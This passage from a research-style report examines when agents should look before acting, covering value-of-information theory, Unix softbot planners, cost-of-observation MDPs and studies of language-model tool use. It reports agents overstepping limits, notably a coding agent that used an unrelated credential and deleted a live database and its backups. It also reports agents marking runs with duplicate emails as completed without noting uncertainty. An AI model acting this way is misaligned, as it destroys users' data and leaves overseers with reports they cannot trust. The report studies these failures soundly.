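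An agent could check the state first, but the check is another read. To find out whether a robot's controller is in standby, the agent might have to send it a message, which is what the agent was trying to avoid. Duggan recommends getting the information elsewhere, for instance from the tables that network switches already keep, or by following the cables. If testers examine a live control system, he wants its operators to know beforehand and, if the system can be run by hand, someone present who can do so.

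## How planning theory weighs the cost of looking

If looking might lock an account or wake a robot, an agent has to decide whether the answer is worth the risk. Decision theorists measure an answer's worth by its value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with the answer than without it. Ronald Howard set out this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

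Suppose a report file has become corrupted and an agent has to restore it. Using last night's backup takes $10 of staff time if nobody edited the report today, but $100 if somebody did, because that person has to redo the edits. The IT department can recover the latest good version for $40. The agent estimates a 20% chance that somebody edited the report. Its expected costs are:

use the backup: 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $100 = $28

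ask the IT department: $40

check the edit history, then choose: 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $40 = $16

Without checking, the agent's best choice is the backup, at $28. Checking lowers the cost to $16, so the information is worth $12, and the agent should check if doing so costs less than that. All of this value comes from the case where the check changes the agent's decision. If the IT department charged $120, the agent would use the backup whatever the edit history showed, so the check would be worth nothing.

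### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of information is never negative if the observation is free. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

The proof compares two plans. In the first, the agent chooses an action now, and in the second, it looks and then takes the best action given what it finds. The second plan does at least as well whatever the agent finds, because the first plan's action is still available. It therefore also does at least as well on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. Giving each US state the tax regime that suits it best must produce at least as much income as imposing any single regime on the whole country.

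The theorem is about expectations, so a free observation can still mislead an agent in a particular case. It also depends on several premises, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must cost nothing, and the agent must be sure that it will interpret the result correctly and act on it sensibly. The observation must also leave the relevant facts unchanged and the same actions available. Skyrms illustrates this last premise with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check that it is, which uses it up.

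If a read only costs money, the agent can subtract the price from the value of the information. A $6.25 query that answers the question about the edit history would still leave the agent $5.75 better off. A read that changes the thing the agent is deciding about is harder to handle. Suppose the IT department's system keeps only a fixed number of versions, and opening the edit history saves a new one, which pushes out the last good one. If somebody has edited the report, the agent learns that it needs the IT department, but the check has already removed the version the department would have restored. The agent has to use the backup whether or not the report was edited, at the original expected cost of $28. The check is now worth nothing, and any fee would make it a loss. The proof fails because it assumes that the old actions are still available after the read.

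Philosophers have found other exceptions. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and one hand, which a viewer can read only to within one position. For 60 cents, she can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, she has a 50% chance of winning either bet, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a look leaves 52, 53 and 54 possible. Two of these are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. Looking leads to a losing bet at every other position too, so she would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow concede that this depends on a disputed view of what we learn from inexact perception. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds another exception for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities. Side effects are a problem even for an agent with exact probabilities and exact perception.

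### When others know that a player has looked

Information can also hurt when other people respond to someone having it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) uses the example of two manufacturers that each choose how much of the same product to make. In the following illustration, the price is $12 minus $1 for each unit they make in total, and production is free.

If neither manufacturer can see the other's choice, each makes 4 units, the price is $4, and each earns $16. If the second manufacturer can see the first one's output before choosing, and the first knows this, the first makes 6 units. The second would like to punish the first by still making 4, but it would then earn only $8, and it can earn $9 by cutting back to 3. The first earns $18, and the second's ability to look has reduced its own earnings from $16 to $9.

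If the second manufacturer looked in secret, it would lose nothing. The first would make 4 units as before, and the second would see this and also make 4. The second manufacturer loses by looking only because the first knows about it and takes advantage.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can have almost any effect on the players of a game. It can help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, and it can also hurt both. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception, but only under certain conditions.

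A read receipt triggered by a software agent can therefore do more than cause slight embarrassment. Suppose a colleague writes to the agent's user, "I'll put you down for my Saturday shift unless you object." She can't reasonably take silence for consent while the message is unread, but she can if the agent opens it on Thursday night and a receipt goes out, even though the user hasn't seen the message.

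### Planners for Unix

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington had to describe such effects precisely enough for a program to reason about them. They were building a "softbot" (software robot) that carried out requests by running Unix commands and using internet services.

If a user asks whether a folder is write-protected, a poorly designed planner could write-protect the folder and then truthfully answer "yes". *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner called XII that avoids this by separating goals to bring about a fact ("satisfy") from goals to learn one ("find-out"). XII also separates command effects that change the world ("cause") from those that change only the planner's model of the world ("observe").

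UWL, an earlier planning language from the same group, also had "hands-off" conditions, which forbid the agent to change a given fact. With such a condition on a mailbox's read flags, a planner asked to summarise unread mail would have to use the IMAP command BODY.PEEK[] instead of BODY[]. This works only if someone has listed the change to the flag among the effects of BODY[]. XII likewise needs every command's effects to be described in full. In XII, a hidden side effect is a missing "cause" line, and the planner has no means of detecting the omission.

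XII's description of "ls", the command that lists a folder, has only "observe" effects. But before the softbot can run the command, it has to be in the right folder, and the folder has to be readable. Both are "satisfy" conditions, which a planner may meet by changing things. To look inside a locked folder, the softbot could first change the folder's permissions. Golden and colleagues note that preparing for a look can take any amount of planning, so there is no fixed limit on the effort an unnecessary look can waste.

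Golden and colleagues therefore wanted the softbot to recognise when it already knew the answer. Older planners treated anything missing from their model as false, which is unsafe for an agent that has seen only part of a computer. But an agent that never makes this assumption can't be sure that it has seen enough. XII instead records the areas where its knowledge is complete, which Golden and colleagues call local closed-world information. After listing every file in the folder /tex, the softbot stores the names and a note that there are no others. If someone then asks whether thesis.tex is in /tex and it isn't among the stored names, the softbot can answer "no" without looking again.

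The planner has to withdraw such a note when it stops being true. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a folder and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows all the lengths. Moving a file into the folder can have the same effect, but moving one out does not, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on two sets of problems, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contains "theorem".

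| Problems | Complete-knowledge notes | Plans examined | Steps executed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 s |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 s |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 s |
| 14, all solvable | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 s |

The notes saved the most in the set that included unsolvable problems, because without the notes the softbot kept looking for something that didn't exist. The true difference is probably larger, since the softbot gave up on eight of those 22 problems after 100 seconds when it had no notes. In a typical file search without the notes, it ran "ls" 16 times and "pwd", which shows the current folder, six times for no benefit. With the notes, it made no redundant reads.

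These savings depend on the world changing more slowly than the agent works. On a shared drive, a colleague can add a file a second after the softbot has listed the folder. The softbot therefore gave its beliefs expiry times, so it had to repeat some reads.

The group also considered when a search was worth the effort. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) discuss a request to send some memos to "Mitchell at CMU". The softbot can easily look up every Mitchell at the university. If the user leaves out "at CMU", it would have to search the whole internet, so it first estimates the effort required and, if that is high, asks the user for more details. Etzioni and Weld also wanted a softbot to be "thrifty" with valuable resources and "tidy", for example by recompressing files that it had unpacked for a search. They had not implemented these safety ideas at the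 time.

Sometimes it is better to act first and look afterwards. *Leap Before You Look* (Golden, 1998) presents PUCCINI, a planner that can do this. PUCCINI can assume something it doesn't know and add a later step to verify it, according to *Look before you Leap* (Sikorski, 2003), a student's review of the paper. For instance, an agent could run a command that makes a file readable if the user owns it, then check whether the file is readable, without first checking who owns it. Sikorski adds that this could greatly increase the number of plans to consider, because the planner also has to choose its assumptions.

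Acting first is a bad idea if the agent cannot undo a mistake. Golden and colleagues mention Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a tiger. He can find out which only by opening one. Opening the other door is a winning plan, but no planner could guarantee to find it.

### The widget and the flash photograph

XII could track what looking would change, but it did not use probabilities. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013; first appeared in 1994) adds probabilities and works through an example.

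A robot has to paint a widget, process it and notify its supervisor. Processing means shipping a sound widget or rejecting a flawed one. The chance of a flaw is 30%. The robot can't see flaws, but it can inspect for blemishes, which every flawed widget has at the start. When there is a blemish, the inspection reports "bad" 90% of the time and "ok" the other 10%. It always reports "ok" when there is none.

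A robot that does not inspect can do no better than assume that the widget is sound, paint it, ship it and notify the supervisor. This succeeds 70% of the time. If it inspects first, it ships widgets that are "ok" and rejects those that are "bad". It then fails only if the widget is flawed and the inspection misses the blemish:

0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The robot now succeeds 97% of the time, so the inspection adds 0.27 to its chance of success. (These figures assume that painting always works. Draper and colleagues also let it fail 5% of the time, which lowers both chances by the same proportion, to 0.665 and 0.9215.)

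Paint covers the blemish but leaves the flaw, so an inspection after painting would reveal nothing about the flaw. Inspecting is therefore worth 0.27 before painting and nothing afterwards.

Inspecting changes nothing in this example, so Good's theorem applies. Draper and colleagues then introduce a second sensor that takes a flash photograph. It detects blemishes perfectly, but it needs a charged battery, which it drains, and it lights up the room. Their planner can handle this because each action's description can include both what the action reports and what it changes. If a later step needs the battery, the planner can detect the conflict and look for another plan. It could also take a photograph just to light the room.

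But the planner rates a plan only by its chance of reaching the goal. Draper and colleagues call this their main limitation, because it means the planner cannot account for time, fuel or money. It also ignores any change that does not affect the goal. Even if someone is asleep in the room, the robot will use the flash because it gives perfect information, unless the goal also requires the room to stay dark.

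### How much risk a look is worth

The following calculations extend the widget example and are not part of the paper. Suppose the ordinary inspection breaks the widget with probability q, and a broken widget means failure. The chance of success with an inspection is then 0.97(1 − q). The robot should inspect only if

0.97(1 − q) > 0.70, so q < 1 − 0.70/0.97 ≈ 0.28

The robot can therefore accept a risk of up to about 28%. The limit is this high because the robot knows so little at the start and learns almost everything from one look.

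Many tasks need more than one read. If an agent needs 20 reads for the same gain, and each can independently ruin the task, then all 20 have to go well:

0.97(1 − q)^20 > 0.70, so q < 1 − (0.70/0.97)^(1/20) ≈ 0.016

Each read may now carry a risk of only about 1.6%. With 100 reads, the limit is about 0.3%.

A second look at the same thing is also worth much less than the first. Draper and colleagues treat repeated inspections as independent, so after an "ok", when the widget is already 95.9% likely to be sound, the robot could inspect again and raise its chance of success to 99.6%. The second inspection is worth doing only if its risk of breaking the widget is below about 3.7%.

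So far the harm has fallen on the robot's own task, but much of the harm in the earlier sections falls on someone else. Suppose success is worth $100 to the user, so a look worth 0.27 is worth $27. If the look also has a 1% chance of locking a colleague's account on a day when that would cost her $5,000, the expected harm is $50, and the agent should not look. An agent that counts only its own chance of success would look every time, because the lockout does not lower that chance.

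### Models in which the agent pays to observe

The widget robot looks at most a few times. Other agents must decide at every step whether to look, and researchers often model them with a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. In the standard version, the agent always sees the state.

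In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) study a type of Markov decision process (MDP) in which the agent incurs a cost to see the state. The model, called an "action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP" (ACNO-MDP), comes from a 2021 paper by Nam, Fleming and Brunskill. At each step the agent chooses a pair (a, m). The control action a affects the world, and m is 1 if the agent measures and 0 if it does not. If it measures, it sees the new state exactly and incurs a cost c. If not, it sees nothing and has to rely on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

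Finding the best policy for such a model can take an impractical amount of computation, so Krale and colleagues use a shortcut. The agent first chooses its control action as if it were going to learn the state at the next step anyway. It then decides whether to measure by calculating the "measuring value":

MV = −c + γ Σ b′(s) [ best value in s − value in s of the action it would take blind ]

Here b′(s) is the probability that the next state is s, and γ (the discount factor) reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula gives the value of the information minus c, the penalty for measuring. In the paper's example, one action is right in the next state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the right action earns 1. Acting without measuring earns 0.8 on average and measuring first earns 1 − c, so measuring is worthwhile if c is no more than 0.2.

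The shortcut can lead to poor choices because it ignores the cost of future measurements when choosing an action. A driver would make the same mistake by taking a route that is a minute faster but has so many turns that they have to keep checking the map. Krale and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is never more than the cost of measuring at every step.

They tested Dyna-ATMQ, a learning algorithm based on the shortcut, against two earlier algorithms. In the first test, a step leads to a good state 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and the agent can't tell which it has reached without measuring. Continuing earns 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one, but the agent can also return to the start and try again. An agent that never measures earns 0.8 on average. With γ set to 1, an agent that measures and retries until it reaches the good state earns 1 − c/0.8 on average,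 which is better if c is below 0.16.

At a measurement cost of 0.10, the best possible average is 0.875. Dyna-ATMQ reached 0.86, while the earlier algorithms reached 0.81 and 0.80 without measuring. A simpler variant of Dyna-ATMQ scored only 0.76, which makes the result less impressive. All of the algorithms also stopped measuring at some costs where measuring would still have been worthwhile.

One of the earlier algorithms, from *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), never measures once it has finished learning, apart from random exploration. After each step, it updates its estimates for "act and measure" and "act without measuring" from the same outcome, but subtracts the measurement cost only from the first. Measuring therefore always seems worse by exactly that cost. The algorithm learns not to measure because it has no way to credit a measurement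 with the better decision that follows.

The second test was a small frozen lake with 16 squares, some of them holes, where the agent sometimes slid two squares instead of one. Each measurement subtracted 0.05 from the score, and reaching the goal added 1. Dyna-ATMQ averaged 0.65 and its simpler variant 0.75, both with nearly three measurements per attempt. The earlier algorithms took no measurements and averaged about 0.4. On a lake where the agent could also slide sideways, every algorithm almost always failed. These results are averages over five runs. Scores fell quickly on larger lakes, and a mailbox has far more possible states than the 16-square lake.

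### Measurements that change the state

In an ACNO-MDP, measuring has a cost, but Krale and colleagues define it as affecting only what the agent observes. This assumption is reasonable for a satellite image, but it leaves out most of the side effects in this subject, and both the shortcut and the proof depend on it. The proof uses the fact that if measuring had no cost, an agent could do no better than to measure at every step, which is Good's theorem applied repeatedly. If measuring can use up a link or lock an account, always measuring may be a terrible policy even with no measurement cost, so the limit on the loss no longer follows.

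Related models also deduct a penalty from the agent's reward when it observes. In *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), an agent that chooses not to observe has to keep repeating its last action. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent decides how many steps to take before it looks again.

A more general model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), lets one action affect both the state and what the agent sees. For example, opening a message can return its text and set its flag. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that in applications such as radar, an action affects only the observation, since pointing the antenna does not move the aircraft. General POMDPs, however, are computationally intractable without some further structure.

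*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) offers a compromise in which each action has its own effect on the world and its own probability of revealing the new state. This includes ACNO-MDPs as a special case and also allows a single action to both inform the agent and change something. The learning algorithm's average loss per attempt shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so 100 times as many attempts make it about ten times smaller. But in this model, any action that reveals the state reveals all of it, whereas an agent that opens a message sees the text but usually not the flag, the log entry or the receipt.

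To correct the measuring value for a side effect, the agent has to compare the future in which it measures with the one in which it does not. In Krale and colleagues' example, suppose measuring also has a probability q of making both actions worthless. The agent then averages 1 − q − c if it measures and 0.8 if it acts blind, so measuring is worthwhile only if q + c is below 0.2. This is easy to calculate if the agent knows q and the harm is immediate.

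### Unknown, delayed and irreversible effects

If an agent does not know the effect of a read, its planning model has to include the possible explanations of the risk as well as its average size, because the same average can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent needs 20 reads with the same tool to raise its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.97, and estimates that each read has a 2% risk of ruining the task. If the risks are independent, all 20 reads go well 67% of the time and the overall chance of success is 0.65, so the agent should not look. If instead there is a 2% chance that the tool is destructive every time and a 98% chance that it is harmless, the overall chance of success is 0.95, so the agent should look.

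Learning the risk by experience takes many reads. To be 95% confident that the risk per read is below 1.6%, an agent would need about 185 harmless reads in a row. It would also have to know that they were harmless. An agent that sees only the text of a message could open thousands without learning whether opening them sends read receipts. Dyna-ATMQ learns by measuring the result of each action in each state the first 20 times. This is fine on a simulated lake, but an agent can't open a single-use link 20 times.

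Planning calculations can give delayed effects almost no weight. Krale and colleagues' algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a common value, so harm that arrives 100 steps later counts for 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its real size. Harm that arrives after the task has ended doesn't count at all. The model needs to include pending effects, such as a receipt that is on its way, in the state and keep counting costs after the agent has answered.

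For irreversible effects, the agent should also compare looking now with looking later. Suppose that at midnight an agent finds a link that may contain a figure it needs to finish a task worth $200. There is a 5% chance that the link works only once and that losing it would cost $1,000, so opening it now carries an expected loss of $50. Opening it is better than giving up the task, but waiting is better still, because the user wakes at eight and knows what the link is. The delay would cost $20 and keep the link intact.

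## How language-model agents decide when to look

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a language-model agent is usually not given probabilities and costs to compare. It chooses its next tool call by generating text, and whether it checks before acting depends on its training, its instructions and what its tools return. In tests, the same model may look up facts it could have stated correctly without a tool, then change something it has not checked.

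### Telling an agent the odds

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a model would consider the reward it loses by looking if given the relevant probabilities. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and every look multiplies the reward by a factor of at most 1. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a correct answer earns 0.5 after one look and 0.25 after two. The prompt always includes the factor.

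In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can check a box or guess. Suppose the chances are 4% for A, 68% for B and 28% for C, and the factor is 0.2. If the agent checks B and finds it empty, its best guess is C:

guess B now: 0.68

check B, then choose: 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.28) = 0.192

The agent should guess. Given the probabilities, the model did this calculation and guessed B. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it checked A, the least likely box, then checked B, then guessed C, earning 0.04.

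In 100 such games, the model followed the best strategy 94% of the time with the probabilities and 23% without them. That comparison is a little unfair, because the best strategy depends on the probabilities. When the model had the probabilities but could not reason step by step, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, which is better evidence of what it needed.

In the second task, the agent answered 1,000 factual questions, either from memory or after retrieving a document. Every version was told its typical accuracy after retrieving. The Calibrate-Then-Act version was also given an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory. To get this estimate, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected the figure using its results on other questions. The model's own figures were off by 62 percentage points on average, and the corrected ones by 3.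 Since the model could answer only 23% of the questions from memory, most of its error must have been overconfidence. An agent that relied on its uncorrected confidence would hardly ever look anything up.

| Agent | Retrieves | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
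| Decides with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Decides with reasoning and the estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The penalty for retrieving was large, with factors between 0.1 and 0.65, so always retrieving earned less than never retrieving, even though it more than doubled the number of correct answers. Without reasoning, the model retrieved far too often. With reasoning, it retrieved less, but the size of the penalty only weakly influenced its choices. The estimate raised the reward only slightly. It had a clearer effect on when the model retrieved, which was now often when the penalty was small and rarely when it was large.

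The third task was to answer a question about a data file in an unknown format. The agent could run a test that revealed one detail of the format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the columns, or it could guess the format and run its code. File names gave hints, such as "_eu", which made semicolons likely. A small separate program estimated format probabilities from each name. Its best guess was right 67% of the time, which was about the maximum possible because the formats were partly random.

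Ding and colleagues also trained agents on this task with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that earn more reward. An agent trained without the probabilities earned an average reward of 0.259, and one trained with them earned 0.268. The difference was statistically significant only where the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test. The agent trained without the probabilities always ran a test before its code, even when running the code carried half the penalty of a test.

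The probabilities also had to be accurate to help. When Ding and colleagues degraded them until the best guess was right only 52% of the time, the reward fell to 0.251, less than the agent earned with no probabilities. Confidently wrong probabilities lowered it to 0.203.

These tasks are ordinary value-of-information problems, in which a look has no effect except its stated penalty. In an essay that reports no experiment, Liu and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of each look's value doesn't help an agent whose tools lack the look it needs. They also warn that a single penalty figure combines several different drawbacks, and that privacy and safety may work better as limits than as part of that figure. With a limit, an agent could not accept locking a colleague's account in exchange for a useful answer.

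### Looking up what the model already knows

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary tool use on school-level maths problems. They called a problem simple for a given model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts, and complex otherwise. They then offered each model tools and counted how often it called them.

Six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, called tools almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones, averaging 0.53 and 0.58 calls per problem. The difference between models was much larger, with GPT-5.2 averaging 0.10 calls on simple problems and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaging 0.98. With tools available, the six models' accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on simple problems and rose from 16% to 46% on complex ones. Sorting problems by the first eight attempts probably exaggerates both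 changes, because a model that happened to solve a problem unusually often in those attempts will tend to do worse in the next eight, and vice versa.

Training seems to explain some of the excess calls. Open models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning made 1.42 calls per simple problem, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models. They were rewarded for a correct final answer, which does not discourage useless calls. When Zeng and colleagues also made the reward depend on the number of calls, a model with 7 billion parameters made 67% fewer calls and one with 32 billion made 61% fewer, with no loss of accuracy.

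Some of the same models also looked too little. Gemini 3 and Qwen3-8B often made no call on problems they almost never solved without one. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the models' mistaken belief that they had already found the answer.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) suggests that models don't fully use the information they contain about when a tool is needed. A simple statistical probe of a model's internal activity could predict whether it needed a tool, even in models that failed when told to reason about this before acting. Letting the probe decide reduced unnecessary calls and preserved accuracy on hard tasks. *SMART* (2025) had earlier reported overuse of tools in Llama and Mistral models and in two early agents, XAgent and AgentGPT. Both agents repeatedly called tools on 50 questions that needed none.

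These studies count a tool call as unnecessary if the model could have answered without it. That standard is sensible for arithmetic or the capital of France, but no model can have memorised whether a user's folder is empty this morning. An agent that has learned to make fewer calls on maths problems might also delete a folder without first checking what is in it, and a maths test would not reveal this.

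Limiting the number of calls an agent can make does not ensure that it chooses them well. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web search agents did no better with just a larger call budget, because they did not keep track of it. They made better use of extra calls once an add-on kept them informed of their budget.

An agent with no limit on its calls can also look too often. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B queried one information channel several hundred times in a single step. A call budget would have stopped this, but it counts all calls equally. Seven page fetches use as much of the budget as seven logins with an outdated password, but only the logins lock the account.

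### Acting on the one record in view

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that look too little before taking an action they cannot undo. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. There are two reservations under that name, and the researchers varied how much of this ambiguity the search result showed. Since nobody had told the agent which one to cancel, the right response was to ask.

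The tests covered 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). The table shows the share of runs, across all 16 tasks, in which the agent went ahead.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no hint of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
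| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

With the count, one more read would have shown the second record. Most of the earlier agents made that read in fewer than half of their runs. They went ahead about three quarters of the time when they skipped the read, but rarely after making it.

The agents chose whether to make the extra read, so it may not have caused their caution. But Zhao and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning, and it did matter in at least one model. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in over 90% of runs, up from under 10%. It then acted in under 5% of the runs with two records, but still acted in nearly all of the runs with one.

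When the search count included a second record, the newest models always opened it. When the search gave no hint of a second record, they cancelled as readily as if there were only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every possible read gives the same results whether there is one record or two, an agent that does not ask the user must act equally often in both cases.

It is less clear how often real tools leave out the hint. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the MCP and similar tools that limit their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed. But nearly all of these return at least ten records, so a search would show both Sophia Silvas.

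A statement from the user can prompt an agent to check, because it gives the agent something to compare with the record. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete something, such as a folder, that still contained one item according to its record. The 27 agents that acted most reliably on true claims went ahead with the deletion in 67% of runs when the user had not mentioned the contents, but in only 28% when the user had said "It is empty."

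The harm also appeared in tau-bench, a standard benchmark that simulates a shop's customer service. Its lookup tool returns the first customer who matches a name and zip code. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of its tasks. When the tool returned the added customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. They revealed the added customer's data in 93% of conversations, and the share of completed tasks fell from 65% to 10%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

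When the tool returned both customers instead, wrong-account changes fell from about 12% to 5%, averaged over the two possible orders. But agents mostly told the customers apart by opening both profiles, and as a side effect they sometimes repeated the other customer's details to the user. This happened in 30% of conversations even when the user could have shown which customer they were by giving a street address.

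### When the check comes too late or not at all

An agent can read often and still skip a read it needs. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on an agent, such as reading or listing the existing files before writing a new one and reading the new file afterwards. Without this system, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash made 685 reads and 281 writes over 43 tasks and broke at least one rule in 21 of them. With it, the agent made 658 reads and only 62 writes and broke no rules. The number of reads barely changed, so the difference was in how much the agent wrote between them.

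In one of those tasks, the unguarded agent made only two calls. It fetched a list of experiments, then wrote the best one to a file without checking whether the file already existed. This broke a rule, but the file might have held nothing worth keeping.

In customer-service tasks, *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model made an average of 2.53 reads in successful attempts and 1.14 in failed ones. The playbook built on these results includes a warning that an agent with fewer than two reads has probably not read enough. The extra reads may not have caused the successes, because some failed attempts may have ended early.

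Checking also has limits. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when an error leaves it unclear whether a write, such as sending an email, went through. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash carried out the write twice in 20%, 23% and 26% of such cases, respectively. A perfect check of the current state before each retry would have lowered these rates only to 18% or 19%, because the check would miss requests still in transit.

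The agents' reports were a bigger failing than their retries. Of the runs with a duplicate email in another part of the study, agents marked 90% as completed and listed nothing as uncertain in 80%. A user reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second email.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account.

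The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed deletions. The agent wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test copy.

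When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking whether the volume was shared with the live system or reading Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but these checks could have prevented the deletion. The agent also read something it should not have, a credential that nobody had given it for this task.

According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the disruption to PocketOS and its customers lasted 30 hours. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that he blamed Railway's design more than the model, because a single request could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation.

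The missing check would have cost very little. Suppose it costs ten cents in model charges and the outage costs the company $1,000 an hour. Thirty hours then cost $30,000, and

$0.10 ÷ $30,000 = 1 in 300,000

so the check is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 300,000 chance of preventing such a deletion. Few of the side effects in the earlier sections are serious enough to outweigh a benefit like that. Reading a page of documentation or the details of a storage volume might add a line to a log and use up two requests of a quota.

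Other reported incidents follow the same pattern. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists one in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol worked out a folder's location incorrectly and deleted the user's home directory. Printing the location first would probably have exposed the mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data.

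Incidents like these cannot show how often agents skip a check, because nobody reports the unchecked deletions that turned out fine.

### Predicting what an action will do

An agent could avoid some harm without an extra read if it could predict an action's effect before taking it. *WebGuard* (2025) tests this on web pages. A model examines the page, predicts what a proposed click or entry would do, and labels the action SAFE, LOW or HIGH risk. The researchers also trained models on the labels alone, because their data contained no written reasons. These models may give the right label without predicting the effect.

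*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) introduces a stricter test called SafeWebWorld. The model receives a user's goal, a security policy, a page and a proposed action. It has to describe what would happen, point to the evidence on the page, classify the result as safe or unsafe, and choose whether to carry out the action, block it or ask the user. The benchmark scores these parts separately, so making the right choice doesn't earn a model credit for the evidence.

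Neither test has a separate label for actions that only retrieve information. When a model correctly labels a search button as safe, that could mean it predicted no change or predicted a harmless one. An agent meant to leave an inbox unchanged has to distinguish between the two. Both tests also rely on what the page shows, which helps with a link marked "delete" but not with an invisible tracking image.

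### Effects that nobody mentions

The closest thing to a test of hidden side effects is *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), though it concerns writes. It describes a simulated company built on ServiceNow, a widely used system for managing office work. The company's system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows, which the agent cannot see.

In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. After the first assignment she has more than three items, so a hidden workflow lowers her clearance. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away equipment she is no longer cleared to have. The agent sees only messages saying that its requests succeeded.

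Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks averaging 13 steps. In some runs the agent saw only the usual tool responses, while in others it also saw a log of every change in the database.

| Model | Completed, no log | Completed within the rules, no log | Completed, with log | Completed within the rules, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
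| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

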